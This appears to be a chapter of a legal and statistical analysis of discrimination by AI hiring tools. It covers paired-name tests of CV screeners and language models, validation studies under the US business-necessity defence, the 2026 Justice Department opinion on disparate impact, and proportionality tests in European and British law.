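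Even the finding on direct discrimination was generous to Breeze. A profile text can mention a country of birth, a language or a religious holiday, so an algorithm that reads it may have a good deal of information about ethnicity. The Institute also required little evidence against Breeze, accepting as fact the company's own suspicion that dark-skinned users were at a disadvantage. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that only a statistical analysis could establish this.

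Breeze would have found such an analysis difficult because it had never recorded anyone's ethnicity. A deployer that keeps a characteristic out of its data may be unable to show that people with that characteristic fared as well as others. An employer usually knows or can guess applicants' sex, but it may know nothing about their religion or disability. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in the form of statistical methods that look for signs of unequal treatment without using demographic data. These methods can show an organisation where to investigate, but someone still has to find out whether the people affected belong to a protected group.

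Leaving out the characteristic often fails because other data can act as a proxy for it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of an electricity company whose algorithm identifies a group of customers likely to pay late. They drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company asks them for a €1,000 deposit, without knowing that 90% of the group have dark skin. None of the three facts reveals much about skin colour on its own, but the combination does, and an algorithm can find combinations that no employee would think of.

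One in ten customers in the group does not have dark skin, so the combination is not an exact stand-in for skin colour. A British claimant would therefore probably have to allege indirect discrimination, and the company could then try to justify the deposit. It could not defeat that claim by proving that its data contained no field for skin colour. The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) takes the same view of recruitment. Its guidance *Recruiter of computer?* warns employers that they are responsible even if an algorithm discriminates by accident, including through a criterion that looks innocent.

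In the CV example, the employer could test the argument by deleting names and other obvious signs of sex from the CVs and training a second model to guess each applicant's sex from what is left. If that model did no better than chance, the screener probably had little information about sex either. That result is unlikely with free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with nine language models in which the prose of de-identified CVs still leaked demographic identity. Accurate guesses by the second model would show that the screener could have used this information, but would not prove that it did.

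### The paired test

A paired test checks more directly whether the system uses an applicant's sex. The employer runs each CV once with a male name and once with a female name, then compares the results. Economists developed the method to study human employers, sending them matching applications under different names. Software is easier to test this way, because the same system can process the same CV twice without the first result affecting the second.

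Suppose the employer does this with all 2,000 CVs. In 90 cases the CV passes only with the male name, and in 50 only with the female name. The other 1,860 get the same result both times. If the names affect men's and women's CVs equally, the full results are:

| | Passes with female name | Fails with female name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with male name | 430 | 90 |
| Fails with male name | 50 | 1,430 |

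With male names, 520 CVs pass, or 26%. With female names, 480 pass, or 24%. The net effect of the name is

(90 − 50) / 2,000 = 0.02

or two percentage points. The original gap between men and women was ten points. Giving every woman a male name would raise the number of women who pass from 200 to 220, still 80 fewer than the 300 men.

The test of whether luck could explain the two points uses only the 140 CVs whose result changed. If the screener had no preference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts, 90 and 50, would then have a standard error of √(90 + 50), or about 11.8. The actual difference is 40, or about 3.4 standard errors, which would occur by luck about once in a thousand times.

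Although four-fifths of the gap has nothing to do with names, this result seriously weakens the employer's defence to direct discrimination because it is good evidence that the screener prefers male names. In Britain, since the House of Lords decided *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* in 1999, it has been enough that the characteristic had a significant influence on the decision, even if it was not the main reason.

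A particular claimant's case depends mainly on the test result for her own CV. If the effect is the same for both sexes, about 45 of the 800 rejected women would have passed with a male name. If she is one of them, the employer has more or less proved her case. If she is one of the others, the test helps the employer, because she would have been rejected with a man's name too. She could still argue that the screener reacted to something else that revealed her sex, such as the captaincy of a women's hockey team.

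An American claimant could offer the 90 and 50 as evidence that her employer's stated reason was a pretext, but she would still face the problem of intention.

Even a net effect of zero would not prove that there was no discrimination. If 70 CVs passed only with the male name and 70 only with the female name, men and women would come out equal on average. But 140 results would still have changed with the name, and an applicant cannot be expected to accept discrimination because someone of the other sex suffered it too. These changes may also be random, because language models can give different answers to identical questions. The employer should therefore run each CV again with the same name and count how many results change. The names probably have no effect if about 140 do, but probably matter if only ten do.

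The size of the test also matters, particularly because the deployer bears the burden of persuasion. If the employer had tested only 200 CVs, with results in the same proportions, nine would have passed only with the male name and five only with the female one. That difference is about 1.1 standard errors, which is not statistically significant, so the employer might report that it had found no significant bias. But the 95% range around the estimate would run from about 2 percentage points in favour of women to nearly 6 in favour of men. Because a test this small could easily have missed a real bias, it would be poor proof that there was none.

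A large test in which no result changed with the name would be useful evidence against direct discrimination, at least for the signs of sex that the employer varied, but it would be almost no help against a claim of indirect discrimination. Suppose the screener gives points for an unbroken work history. The man's and woman's versions of each CV have the same history, so they get the same points, but real women still lose points for their career breaks. The employer would have shown that it applies the rule equally to everybody, which is true of most indirect discrimination.

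Changing more of the CV would not solve this problem. The employer should try swapping some other possible signals as well as the name, such as clubs, pronouns or a period of maternity leave. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions on the basis of dialect alone. But if the employer also changed work experience, the two versions would no longer describe equally qualified people, and a difference in their scores might be legitimate. Someone has to decide which differences are signs of sex and which are qualifications, and the parties to a lawsuit are likely to disagree about the maternity leave.

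### Paired tests of language models

Researchers have run such tests on a far larger scale than most employers could. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of CVs to compare how each of fourteen language models treated Black and white applicants, and 48,048 pairs to compare how thirteen treated men and women. Each model in effect decided whether to call the applicant back.

GLM-5.1, a model released in April 2026, favoured Black applicants by 1.6 percentage points (95% range 1.29 to 1.91), contrary to the usual expectation. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs, but chose only the Black applicant in 895 pairs and only the white applicant in 511. That difference is more than ten standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Although the net preference was small, an employer who used the model would have trouble denying direct discrimination against white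 applicants, who have the same protection as anyone else.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes other studies that found preferences in other directions. In one, with more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. In another, advice was least favourable to Black women across 42 prompt templates. In a third, emails about hiring favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the wording of the prompt.

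According to the same review, Vohra and Ravikiran tested job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only by name, and none of their 36 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They made this correction because about two of the 36 would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5% threshold. They had registered their plan in advance. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants did make a difference, with effects about as large as those of the names.

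The results of these studies vary with the model, the prompt and the task, so they don't show that language models are generally biased in one direction or generally fair. For the same reason, neither side in a lawsuit can safely rely on an experiment whose setup differs from the employer's. The employer's own test should use the version of the model that judged the claimant, the same instructions and real applicants' CVs. The employer may also have to build the test itself. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that the standard software for measuring fairness is designed for outcomes from a real population. The software doesn't create the paired CVs or handle the comparisons between them.

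The sensitivity to format also lets the employer mislead the court. It could try ten prompts, find a preference for men in nine and show only the tenth. Submitting a plan written before the test, along with all the results, would make that harder. If the employer's screener ranks applicants against each other, the employer should test rankings, since finding no bias when CVs are rated one at a time may not mean the rankings are unbiased.

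## Validation and the business-necessity defence

In the United States, an employer whose CV screener passes 30% of men and 20% of women can still defeat a discrimination claim by proving business necessity, even if it cannot dispute the gap. Since the 1970s, employers have mainly done this with validation studies, which test whether a selection method measures or predicts job performance.

### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

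The defence comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the labouring department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new employees who wanted to work in any other department to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

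Duke Power had never studied whether its diploma requirement or its tests were related to job performance. An executive testified that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general, but white employees without diplomas were already doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court held that a requirement with a discriminatory effect must have a "manifest relationship" to the job, and that the employer's lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse it. An employer that bought a CV screener because the vendor promised better hires has about as little evidence that the tool's selections are related to the job.

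In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the employer defended its hiring tests with a study it had commissioned four months before the trial. An industrial psychologist spent half a day at the mill and designed a comparison between employees' test scores and their supervisors' opinions of them. The Court found the study defective. The supervisors had judged which of two workers did the "better job", but nobody could tell what standard they had used. The scores matched the supervisors' opinions in some groups of jobs but not in others. The study also covered experienced white workers, many near the top of the promotion ladder, whereas the tests screened younger and less experienced applicants, many of whom were not white.

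*Wards Cove*, the 1989 decision on the burden of persuasion, also lowered the standard for employers. The practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way, but did not have to be essential. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed the rule on the burden but did not define "job related" or "business necessity". Its statement of purposes refers to those concepts as the Supreme Court used them in *Griggs* and later cases before *Wards Cove*, so *Albemarle* remains a good guide to the evidence an employer needs.

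Courts have differed over how strict the standard is. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which most women who applied could not do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully. The authority won in 2002 with evidence that 70% to 90% of those who passed the run could meet physical standards for the job, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. Few CV-screening systems are likely to separate good candidates from bad ones that well.

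Age claims come under a different statute with an easier defence, a "reasonable factor other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a city had given junior police officers proportionally larger pay rises than senior ones, who were usually older. The Supreme Court accepted the city's reason, which was to match salaries in nearby towns, and did not ask whether a fairer method existed. But the Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) that the employer has to prove the defence. That could be difficult for the deployer of an opaque model, because the deployer has to identify the factor before showing that it is reasonable and is not age.

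### Three kinds of validation study

The 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths benchmark, formally the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, recognise three kinds of validation evidence.

A criterion study uses data to show that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance. For a CV screener, the employer would compare the scores of people it hired with a later measure, such as sales, errors or supervisors' ratings. This kind of study suits machine-learning models, since developers already train them to predict an outcome. But that outcome may not be job performance. A model trained on recruiters' past shortlists predicts recruiters' choices, and the employer would still have to show that the applicants it scores highly do better work.

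A content study shows that a test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist. An employer cannot validate a CV screener this way because submitting a CV involves none of the job's work. A content study could suit an AI system that marks a programming exercise, provided the exercise resembles the job and the system's marks agree with those of competent programmers. The Guidelines do not accept content evidence for tests of general traits such as intelligence, personality or judgment.

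A construct study is for tests of traits such as conscientiousness. If a vendor says that its video-interview system measures conscientiousness, the employer would have to show that the trait matters in this job, that the score measures it and not, say, a confident accent, and that people with more of it perform better. According to the Guidelines, a construct study takes more work than the other two approaches and should generally include criterion evidence as well.

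Under the Guidelines, an employer cannot use a test's reputation or its publisher's promotional material in place of evidence. An employer may rely on a vendor's study if, among other things, the people in it did substantially the same work as the employer's own staff. A study of call-centre workers would therefore not validate a screener for accountants. With AI, the vendor may also update the model after the study, a problem that seldom arose with paper tests. The employer then has to show that the results still apply to the version used to assess the claimant.

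Validation studies require extensive documentation. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that declares the Guidelines unconstitutional, counts 34 "essential" items for a criterion study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer has hired 200 people through its CV screener, 60 of them women. A year later it compares their scores with their supervisors' ratings and finds a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. To find the margin of error, a statistician converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

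z = ½ ln(1.25 / 0.75) = 0.255

The standard error is 1/√(200 − 3), or 0.071. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.38. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, and the employer has evidence that the scores are related to the ratings.

The relationship between scores and ratings is modest. If both follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people in the top half by score would also be in the top half by rating, compared with 42% of those in the bottom half by score. That is still useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, and well-regarded selection methods often do little better. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens reviewed decades of studies in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) and estimated that the best method, the structured interview, has a correlation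 of 0.42 with job performance after statistical corrections.

Among the 60 women the correlation is only 0.10, with an interval of about −0.16 to 0.35. Because that interval includes both zero and the full-sample correlation of 0.25, the study has shown neither that the score predicts women's ratings nor that it works worse for women than for men. If men and women had similar average scores and ratings, the correlation among the 140 men would be about 0.31, and the difference between the sexes would be only 1.4 standard errors.

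The sample is too small. Even if the true correlation among women were 0.25, a study of 60 women would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. The employer would need about 120 women for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

The claimant would argue that the employer bears the burden of persuasion and has not proved that the score works for the group it disadvantages. The employer would reply that the statute requires the practice to be job related but does not require separate proof for each sex. Under the Guidelines, an employer should generally investigate whether a test is unfair to a group it disadvantages if this is technically feasible, which depends partly on having enough people. The employer in this example has a reasonable case based on the overall figure, but that case would be much weaker if the employer had enough data on women and had chosen not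 to investigate.

### Ewert v. Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar gap in 2018. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess inmates' risk of reoffending, among other things. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had known for years of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous inmates, but had not done the research to find out.

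Ewert won under a statute that required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used about offenders was accurate. The service breached that duty by relying on scores for Indigenous inmates without trying to find out how accurate they were. The Court said that the service would have to do that research if it wanted to keep using the tools.

Ewert lost his constitutional discrimination claim because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates. He had to prove that the tools harmed them, and nobody had done the study that could have shown it. He won his claim under the accuracy duty because of the same missing research. Under that duty, the service had to explain why it had not checked whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous inmates.

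*Ewert* does not bind American courts, and it concerned a duty that private employers do not have under Title VII. But its reasoning would help a claimant who has proved a disparate impact, because the employer then has the burden of showing that its tool works. A vendor's study that included hardly any members of the claimant's group would not be enough to show this.

### The people missing from the study

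The employer in the example has ratings only for people it hired, which usually makes a score look less predictive than it is. If the screener passes the top quarter of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, the scores of those who pass vary about half as much as the scores of all applicants. A correlation of 0.25 among those who pass would then correspond to about 0.46 among all applicants.

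During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces admitted 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their test results. In *Personnel Selection* (1949), the psychologist Robert Thorndike reported a correlation of 0.64 between their overall aptitude scores and their success in training. Among the 136 who would have met the later entry standard, the correlation was only 0.18.

An employer could use this to argue for the higher figure, but the correction assumes that scores relate to job performance in the same way among rejected applicants as among those hired. No one has rated the rejected applicants' work, and the claimant is one of them. If the screener wrongly rejects good applicants who took career breaks, the study cannot detect the mistake because it has no ratings for them. Managers then choose among the applicants the screener passes, and if they hire low scorers only after an outstanding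 interview, the low scorers in the study will be unusually good. Experts also disagree about how much to correct. An influential 1998 estimate put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues reduced it to 0.31, mainly because they thought earlier researchers had corrected too much.

The best way to learn how low scorers would perform is to let a random sample of them through, but employers rarely want to hire them. A more practical way is to score the old CVs of staff whom the employer hired before it had the screener, and compare those scores with their job performance. These staff also went through a selection process, but at least it didn't involve the screener.

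### Biased ratings

A correlation with supervisors' ratings can also come from bias. Suppose the score has no relationship to ratings within either sex, but women's scores are one standard deviation lower on average, and prejudiced supervisors also rate them one standard deviation lower. With women making up 30% of the hires, the overall correlation would be

(0.30 × 0.70) / (1 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.17

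If supervisors' ratings are prejudiced, a model's scores can correlate with them without measuring how well anyone works, and a study of 200 people could find that correlation statistically significant. This risk is greatest when the employer trained the model on the same supervisors' past ratings, because the model may have learned their prejudice, and the employer then treats its agreement with them as evidence that the model is valid.

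Calculating the correlation separately for men and women would expose this fault, because in the example just given it would be zero in each group. This check would not expose a prejudice that affects only some women, such as mothers. The employer can also use a measure that depends less on opinion, such as error rates, and keep supervisors from seeing the scores before they rate anyone. Even sales figures are biased if managers give men the better customers.

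### Whether a correlation is enough

Scholars have disagreed since the mid-2010s over whether a deployer that has found a real correlation must also explain it. The journalist Don Peck reported one such correlation in *The Atlantic* in 2013. The recruitment company Gild had found that an affinity for a particular Japanese manga site predicted good programming. If most of the site's visitors are men, an employer that uses this signal will put women at a disadvantage, and it would struggle to argue that reading manga is part of the job.

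In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst concluded, with some alarm, that American law would probably accept such a model. *Albemarle* and the Guidelines allow a test that is "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important parts of the job, and data mining finds such correlations. An employer whose model predicts a job-related outcome therefore has a nearly complete defence, even when the correlation reflects past prejudice or flaws in the data.

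Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that the defence would be circular if correlation were enough to establish it, because an employer could justify a model built from correlations by pointing to those correlations. She would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, including that errors or bias in the data do not explain its results.

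James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich went further in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), which they wrote as the judgment of an imaginary court. Their court requires an employer whose model has a disparate impact to explain why the model's scores correlate with job performance. Without that explanation, the model may only be detecting who belongs to the disadvantaged group, and the employer would benefit from its own failure to understand the model it chose.

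There are good arguments against requiring an employer to explain a correlation. The Guidelines do not require a criterion study to explain why a predictor works, and employers used questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds on purely statistical grounds long before machine learning. Doctors also prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. An employer that must supply an explanation can usually find one. It could say that manga readers are curious or persistent, and a judge would have little means of telling whether that was the real reason.

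But the comparison with drugs helps the employer less than it seems to. In a drug trial, researchers assign the drug at random, which rules out most other explanations for the result. A validation study usually has no equivalent, so the employer has to rule out other explanations another way. Burrows frames the legal question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A signal such as a visit to a manga site may predict good work without measuring any part of it, and can stop predicting it when the applicants or the site change.

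Courts could reasonably require more than a single correlation but less than a full explanation. The employer would have to test the most likely explanations for the correlation, both legitimate and illegitimate. It would check whether the score still predicts performance within each sex, whether it predicts something other than supervisors' opinions, and whether it works on applicants from a later year. An employer can run these tests without understanding the model. If the results are good, also requiring an explanation of why an interest in manga predicts performance would add little. The statute does not clearly require these tests, though, and Barocas and Selbst may be right about what a court would accept.

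### The Justice Department's opinion

The opinion of 9 June 2026 would make most of this evidence unnecessary. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote it at the request of the EEOC's chair. The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to even them out, and that the Constitution forbids the government to pressure them into doing so. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence to think it would lose a disparate-impact case.

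The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It therefore limits claims in three ways. The bar for business necessity is low, the claimant must prove causation and plausibly allege it from the start, and an alternative practice must work equally well for the employer once cost is taken into account. The causation requirement is the least novel, because it is already in the statute. The change to business necessity is much larger. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job related, and would hold an employer liable only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness". None of its examples is an AI system, but almost any CV screener trained on employee data would pass that test. The employer in the worked example would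 not need its correlation of 0.25, and the uncertain result for women would hardly matter.

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court struck down two requirements, one of which was a high-school diploma. The Office of Legal Counsel attributes that ruling to the serious risk that Duke Power had discriminated on purpose, since it had segregated its jobs and had introduced its tests on the day the law took effect. That suspicion is fair, but it was not the Court's reasoning, because the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent.

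The complaint about validation is more persuasive. The opinion describes the requirements as costly and incomprehensible to a typical employer, and a firm that hires ten people a year cannot run its own criterion study. The Guidelines do not require validation where there is no adverse impact, but the Office of Legal Counsel objects that an employer must check for an impact to know whether there is one, and that almost every practice has some impact on some group. It draws on *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, in which Heriot (2020) finds it difficult to think of any real job qualification that does not disadvantage some group. AI strengthens this point because even trivial gaps become statistically significant when a system screens enough applicants. However, a court could deal with trivial gaps by requiring a larger disparity before the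 employer has to justify the practice, without excusing employers who have large gaps and no evidence.

Employers can also meet the existing standard. The opinion cites *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) as an example of expensive litigation over validation, but Boston, one of the defendants, won by persuading the courts that its exam for police sergeants was valid.

### The critics, and why courts need not follow it

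Kim and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia University later replied to the opinion. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the statute does not require racial proportionality and that the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence that the statute forces employers to discriminate. *Ricci* is some evidence that an employer may discriminate in response to the statute. But the Court ruled for the firefighters, so employers have known since 2009 that discarding test results because of race can itself be unlawful.

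A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, words that do not mention motive. They also object that the opinion would let employers use AI screeners without validating them against the job. The burden of proof supports their case, because Congress requires employers to prove that a test is job related, and presuming that most tests are would relieve employers of much of that burden.

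The opinion guides federal agencies, but it cannot amend a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, and judges need only give it the weight its arguments deserve. Private lawsuits therefore continue, and state agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which require testing that federal law does not. A later administration could withdraw the opinion while a lawsuit over a 2026 hiring decision is still pending.

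The Supreme Court could nevertheless move in the same direction. The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Court confined part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former EEOC leaders reply that a case about drawing congressional districts by race is a poor guide to employment law. The civil-rights research group PRRAC (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a challenge to race-neutral school admissions policies in Montgomery County, Maryland. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the Court's treatment of disparate-impact evidence in that case could affect employment law.

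### The rules in December 2026

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and a separate, slower proposal to end the record-keeping requirements. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review in October. The EEOC does not appear to have published the final rule by early December, so the Guidelines formally remained in place, although the agency that enforces them no longer defended them.

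The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has moved faster and removed the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. It still requires federal agencies to use job-related selection methods based on a sound analysis of the job. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

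Rescinding the Guidelines would have a limited effect because their validation standards were always guidance. The EEOC acknowledges that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. According to the National Law Review, employers must still prove business necessity but lose an officially approved method of doing so. A good validation study may still help them, because courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles. The Supreme Court applied similar ones in *Albemarle*, and industrial psychologists have their own professional standards.

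Lenders and landlords face different statutes. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department moved in January 2026 to remove its own regulation on such claims, but it cannot undo the Court's decision. A tenant-screening company can still face a claim, with less official guidance on how a court should assess it.

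The law is less certain for credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and lenders long assumed that it did, largely because of the regulations. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes those regulations, proposed revising them to state that the Act does not cover it. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. An applicant rejected by a credit model may therefore have to persuade a court that the Act allows disparate-impact claims before the lender has to show that its model predicts who will repay.

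## Proportionality in European and British law

A European or British employer in the CV example would instead have to prove that the screener is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a test called objective justification. Europe and Britain have no official equivalent of the US Uniform Guidelines, which list the studies an employer can use as proof. Judges developed the objective justification test in cases about pensions, electricity meters and promotion rules, and a tribunal would have to apply it to an AI system by analogy.

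### Where the test comes from

Bilka, a German department-store chain, gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. The rule excluded far more women than men. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the German court could accept the rule if it served a real need of the business and was both appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

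The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a fuller version of the test in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company had put the meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts they were below two metres. The company said that people in the district had tampered with meters and connected themselves illegally. It had to prove that it had a legitimate aim, that high meters served this aim, and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Even then, the practice would be unlawful if the harm was out of proportion to the aim.

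The deployer bears the burden of persuasion throughout, and cannot meet it by showing that other sensible employers would have made the same choice. In the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), Lady Hale confirmed that the tribunal must itself weigh the employer's needs against the discriminatory effect. A vendor's evidence that its other customers are satisfied would therefore do little to justify the deployer's decision.

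The deployer also cannot wait for the claimant to explain the gap. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion to certain grades. Minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and candidates aged 35 or older passed at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate, but nobody knew why. In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the reason, as long as the test caused the disadvantage. An employer whose model gives women lower scores for unknown reasons is in the same position as the Home Office. Not knowing the reason may even make its defence harder, because the employer cannot identify a particular criterion and explain its purpose.

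The employer can still defeat an individual claim by showing that the screener did not harm this claimant. In *Essop*, Lady Hale gave the example of a candidate who failed because he did not turn up for the test. An applicant whose CV lacked a legally required licence might lose their claim for a similar reason.

### Proving a legitimate aim

Preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim in *CHEZ*, but the company had to prove that the tampering had happened and how extensive it was. Because some 25 years had passed, it also had to explain why there was still a major risk. The Court of Justice did not let it rely on "common knowledge".

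An employer would be making the same mistake if it said everyone knows that reading 2,000 CVs by hand takes too long. It needs a business case from the time of the purchase, with the number of applications, the hours recruiters spent on them and the number of good candidates who took another job while they waited. The figures also have to show a present need, so high application numbers in 2023 are poor evidence for using the screener in 2026 if applications have since fallen.

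Saving money is a less secure aim. In *Hill*, a 1998 case, the Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. British courts took this to mean that cost could count only alongside some other factor, an approach known as "costs plus". The Court of Appeal revised this approach in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), as Soakell (2021) describes in *Budget considerations can justify indirect discrimination (UK)*. Under public-sector pay restraint, probation officers moved up one pay point a year instead of three, so Heskett would need 23 years to reach the top of the scale rather than seven or eight. This disadvantaged younger officers, who had more pay points left to gain. The court accepted that an employer's need to cut spending to balance its books can be a legitimate aim. Shoosmiths' *Can discrimination be justified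 on the grounds of costs alone* quotes the ruling that an aim "solely to avoid increased costs" is not legitimate.

Suppose recruiters take six minutes to read a CV. Reading all 2,000 would take 200 hours, and reading only the 500 that the screener passes would take 50. At £25 an hour, the screener saves £3,750. If the employer simply prefers to keep the money, *Heskett* counts against it. If its recruitment budget has been cut and it has no one to do the other 150 hours of reading, it has a better case, and the letter cutting the budget would be useful evidence. An employer that needs to fill the posts within two weeks can rely on speed, which is a separate need from saving money, but it should be able to show why the deadline matters.

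The distinction is easy to exploit because every employer has a budget. Mondaq's *Justifying indirect discrimination* explains that an employer must be reducing its spending in response to financial constraints, and the Court of Appeal wanted tribunals to consider the whole picture rather than look for an extra factor. If staff celebrated the savings in an internal email, it could therefore badly damage the employer's case. The savings may also be smaller than they look. Xenidis argues that operating AI lawfully may be costly because it requires testing, representative data and trained staff. A single validation study could cost more than £3,750.

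### Proving that the screener serves the aim

The evidence needed to show suitability depends on the employer's aim. If the employer wants to save recruiters' time, it can count the hours saved. If it wants better hires, it needs something like the validation study in the earlier example, which found a correlation of 0.25 between scores and later ratings. *Homer* gives the example of an employer that wants to reward experience but sets pay by age, regardless of experience. An employer would make a similar mistake if it said it wanted reliable staff but used a screener that mainly rewards well-written CVs.

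The threshold is not high, so a modest correlation should be enough. In *CHEZ*, the Court thought that placing meters high up was probably an effective way to prevent tampering, and the British test requires, among other things, a rational connection between the measure and its objective.

A comparison with the previous process would strengthen the case. The employer could give recruiters a random sample of 200 rejected CVs, with the scores hidden, and ask which applicants they would have interviewed. If they chose only six, the screener would be losing few people the recruiters wanted. The employer should also work out what share of men and women passed under the old process. If recruiters used to pass 28% of men and 24% of women, the screener has widened the gap, but if they used to pass 33% and 17%, it has narrowed it. A narrower gap would help the employer even though women are still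 at a disadvantage.

### Proving that nothing less harmful would do

An employer that relies only on speed has difficulty at this stage, because it could choose 500 of the 2,000 CVs by lottery and save the same 150 hours without disadvantaging women. To explain why it did not use a lottery, the employer has to say that it wants to save time without losing good applicants, and it then needs evidence that the screener finds them.

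The other options might include dropping the points for an unbroken work history, having recruiters read the CVs that fall just below the cut-off, or replacing the screener with a short work test. A useful record would list the options the employer considered and the figures that led it to reject each one. The practice of similar organisations is also evidence. In *CHEZ*, Bulgaria's equality body told the Court that other electricity companies had stopped placing meters high up and used other methods to prevent tampering. If a competitor fills the same jobs without penalising career breaks, a claimant will ask why this employer cannot do the same.

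The standard in Britain is reasonable necessity, so the employer need not prove that its business would collapse without the screener. The law is less clear about how much extra cost the employer must accept. Under *Hill*, it could not reject a fairer method only because that method costs £3,750 more. But if the method cost a hundred times as much, a tribunal might well decide that the employer could not reasonably adopt it.

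Claimants also need to explore alternatives at the original hearing, as Naeem's case shows. The UK Supreme Court decided it together with *Essop*. Naeem was a Muslim prison chaplain whose pay depended on length of service. The Prison Service had given Muslim chaplains salaried posts only since 2002, so in 2011 they earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The tribunal found the scheme justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter pay scale. An appeal tribunal disagreed and suggested alternatives, such as backdating Naeem's service. The Supreme Court left the first tribunal's finding in place. Whether an alternative existed was a question of fact, and if the parties had not fully explored it at the original hearing, judges could not do so on appeal.

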